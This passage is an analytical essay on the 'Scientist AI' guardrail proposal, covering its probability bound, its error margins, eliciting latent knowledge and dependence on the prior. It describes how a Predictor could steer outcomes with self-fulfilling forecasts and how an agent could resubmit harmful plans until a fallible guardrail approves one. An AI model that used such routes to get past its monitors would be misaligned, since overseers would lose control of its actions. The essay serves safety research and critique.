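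In one of the paper's examples, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and the probability of moving right equals the published forecast if that forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every such forecast is accurate, so a Predictor could steer the number towards 5 by forecasting 0.75 below 5 and 0.25 above it. A Predictor with the required mirror symmetry couldn't do this, because steering towards 5 from one position would require steering equally towards −5 from the mirror-image position. But it could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

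### What exists by late 2026

The main formal result is a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Here "dangerous" means that using the Predictor behind its guardrail would raise the log odds of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount, compared with never releasing an answer. The bound is

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

The definition of R groups the possible Predictors by how far they are from the correct posterior, as measured by the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's dangerous share. After training, the dangerous share in each group is therefore at most C × R, and so is the average over the groups.

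If R is one in a billion, the bound is one in a million when C is 1,000. When C is a billion, the bound is 1, which every probability satisfies. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. They argue that C should be small because training does not favour harmful Predictors, and that R should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors.

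The paper illustrates the second argument with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgements for each of them. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence, but the illustration does, and errors in neural networks often have common causes. If one Predictor in 1,000 failed to recognise a slow form of manipulation, and this gap produced all 10,000 errors, the share would be at least 10⁻³. According to an appendix, the argument can fail if harmful errors coincide with ways in which Predictors of similar quality commonly differ.

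The bound also measures danger by the correct posterior, not by what would really happen. It leaves out honest mistakes, misuse, and agents that people build around the Predictor. The argument also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor were perfect, which is not guaranteed. A hundred answers that each raise the log odds of harm by 0.05 together raise them by 5, which increases a risk of one in 10,000 to about 1.5 per cent.

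The engineering is less advanced than the theory. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to start by fine-tuning an existing frontier model as a guardrail and later to train a full system from scratch. They cited methods that can sample causal models in proportion to their posterior probability, but these methods work only for short theories in specific domains. The 2026 paper states requirements for converting raw text into suitable records but does not give a complete algorithm, and it leaves testing to future work. *AI Safety* (2026) still describes Scientist AI as a set of design requirements and recommends combining it with independent verification and operational controls.

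### Errors where they matter

Calculating the exact posterior takes far too much computation, and an approximation that is good on average may fail on the questions that matter most. In the example with two theories, the system gets the right answer only if it considers the longer theory. If it drew 20 theories at random from the correct posterior, it would miss the longer one about 9 per cent of the time, and would then report a risk of 0.001. It would miss a theory with a weight of 1 per cent about 82 per cent of the time.

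Bengio and colleagues reply that the system can use wide safety margins and decline to answer when it is uncertain, and that more computing power brings its predictions closer to the posterior. They prove that, if the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask, unjustified confidence becomes rare on those questions.

This reply is weaker when an agent is looking for the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If its errors are independent, an agent that submits 10,000 harmful plans has a 0.63 probability of getting at least one approved. The 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and the guarantees in the 2026 paper do not cover adversarial questions.

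*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes a more absolute objection by proving that any algorithm that labels every agent safe or unsafe must mislabel some agent. The proof constructs an agent that runs the algorithm on itself and then does the opposite of what the label implies. If the algorithm labels this agent unsafe, the agent behaves safely, so the error is a false alarm. A guardrail that blocks whatever it can't assess therefore avoids labelling an unsafe agent safe in this case, but it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem rules out a perfect guardrail but gives no estimate of how often a cautious one would fail.

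### Whether a readable statement means what it says

People could check the system's reasoning only if its statements had their ordinary meaning. A variable labelled "this drug is safe" might instead track whether experts would call the drug safe. The two agree whenever the experts are right, and most records of drug safety are what experts wrote. The general problem of getting a model to report what it has inferred, rather than what people would say, is called eliciting latent knowledge.

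The 2026 paper replies that a statement has to fit many kinds of evidence at once, including measurements, translations, contradictions and claims from different sources. A hidden meaning would make the theory longer, so the prior would penalise it. That helps, but the penalty is limited. If the hidden meaning added ten bits to the theory, the prior would favour the ordinary meaning by about 1,000 to one. But if the hidden meaning also made each of 100 records 10 per cent more probable, the records would favour it by nearly 14,000 to one, which would outweigh the prior.

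A theory can also contain separate variables for safety and expert opinion, so the labels can be right even if the theory accurately predicts what experts write. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the labels by checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and whether the system separates truth from opinion in matched pairs of questions. The most informative tests would use cases where later measurements showed that experts were wrong. A system that passed might still have other interpretations, as small networks do under patching. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem, because a network may represent things that it can't express in words.

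### The influence of the prior

When the data don't settle a causal effect, the Scientist AI's answer depends on its prior, as any Bayesian answer would. Its prior favours short theories, but a theory's length depends on the language it is written in. If "weather drives barometer" takes two fewer bits to write than "barometer drives weather", the prior favours it by four to one. Another language might reverse those odds. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues called the choice of language an important question and left open whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough between theories.

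The best defense of these proposals is that a guardrail can work without identifying which theory is true. If either of two plausible theories predicts serious harm, the average predicted risk will usually be high enough to block the action. This works when the prior gives reasonable weight to the theory that predicts harm. If that weight were one in a million, the theory would add less than one in a million to the estimated risk, and more data of the same kind would never correct this.

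Experiments could distinguish the theories, and the 2026 paper assumes that the data eventually reveal as much about the correct causal model as observable facts can. It also assumes that every future variable shares its mechanism with some past variable. This second assumption is the twin model's assumption of unchanged mechanisms, applied to the whole world. It is reasonable for the laws of physics, but harder to apply to a new technology or to people's reactions to an unprecedented AI system, because someone has to decide which past mechanism is relevant.
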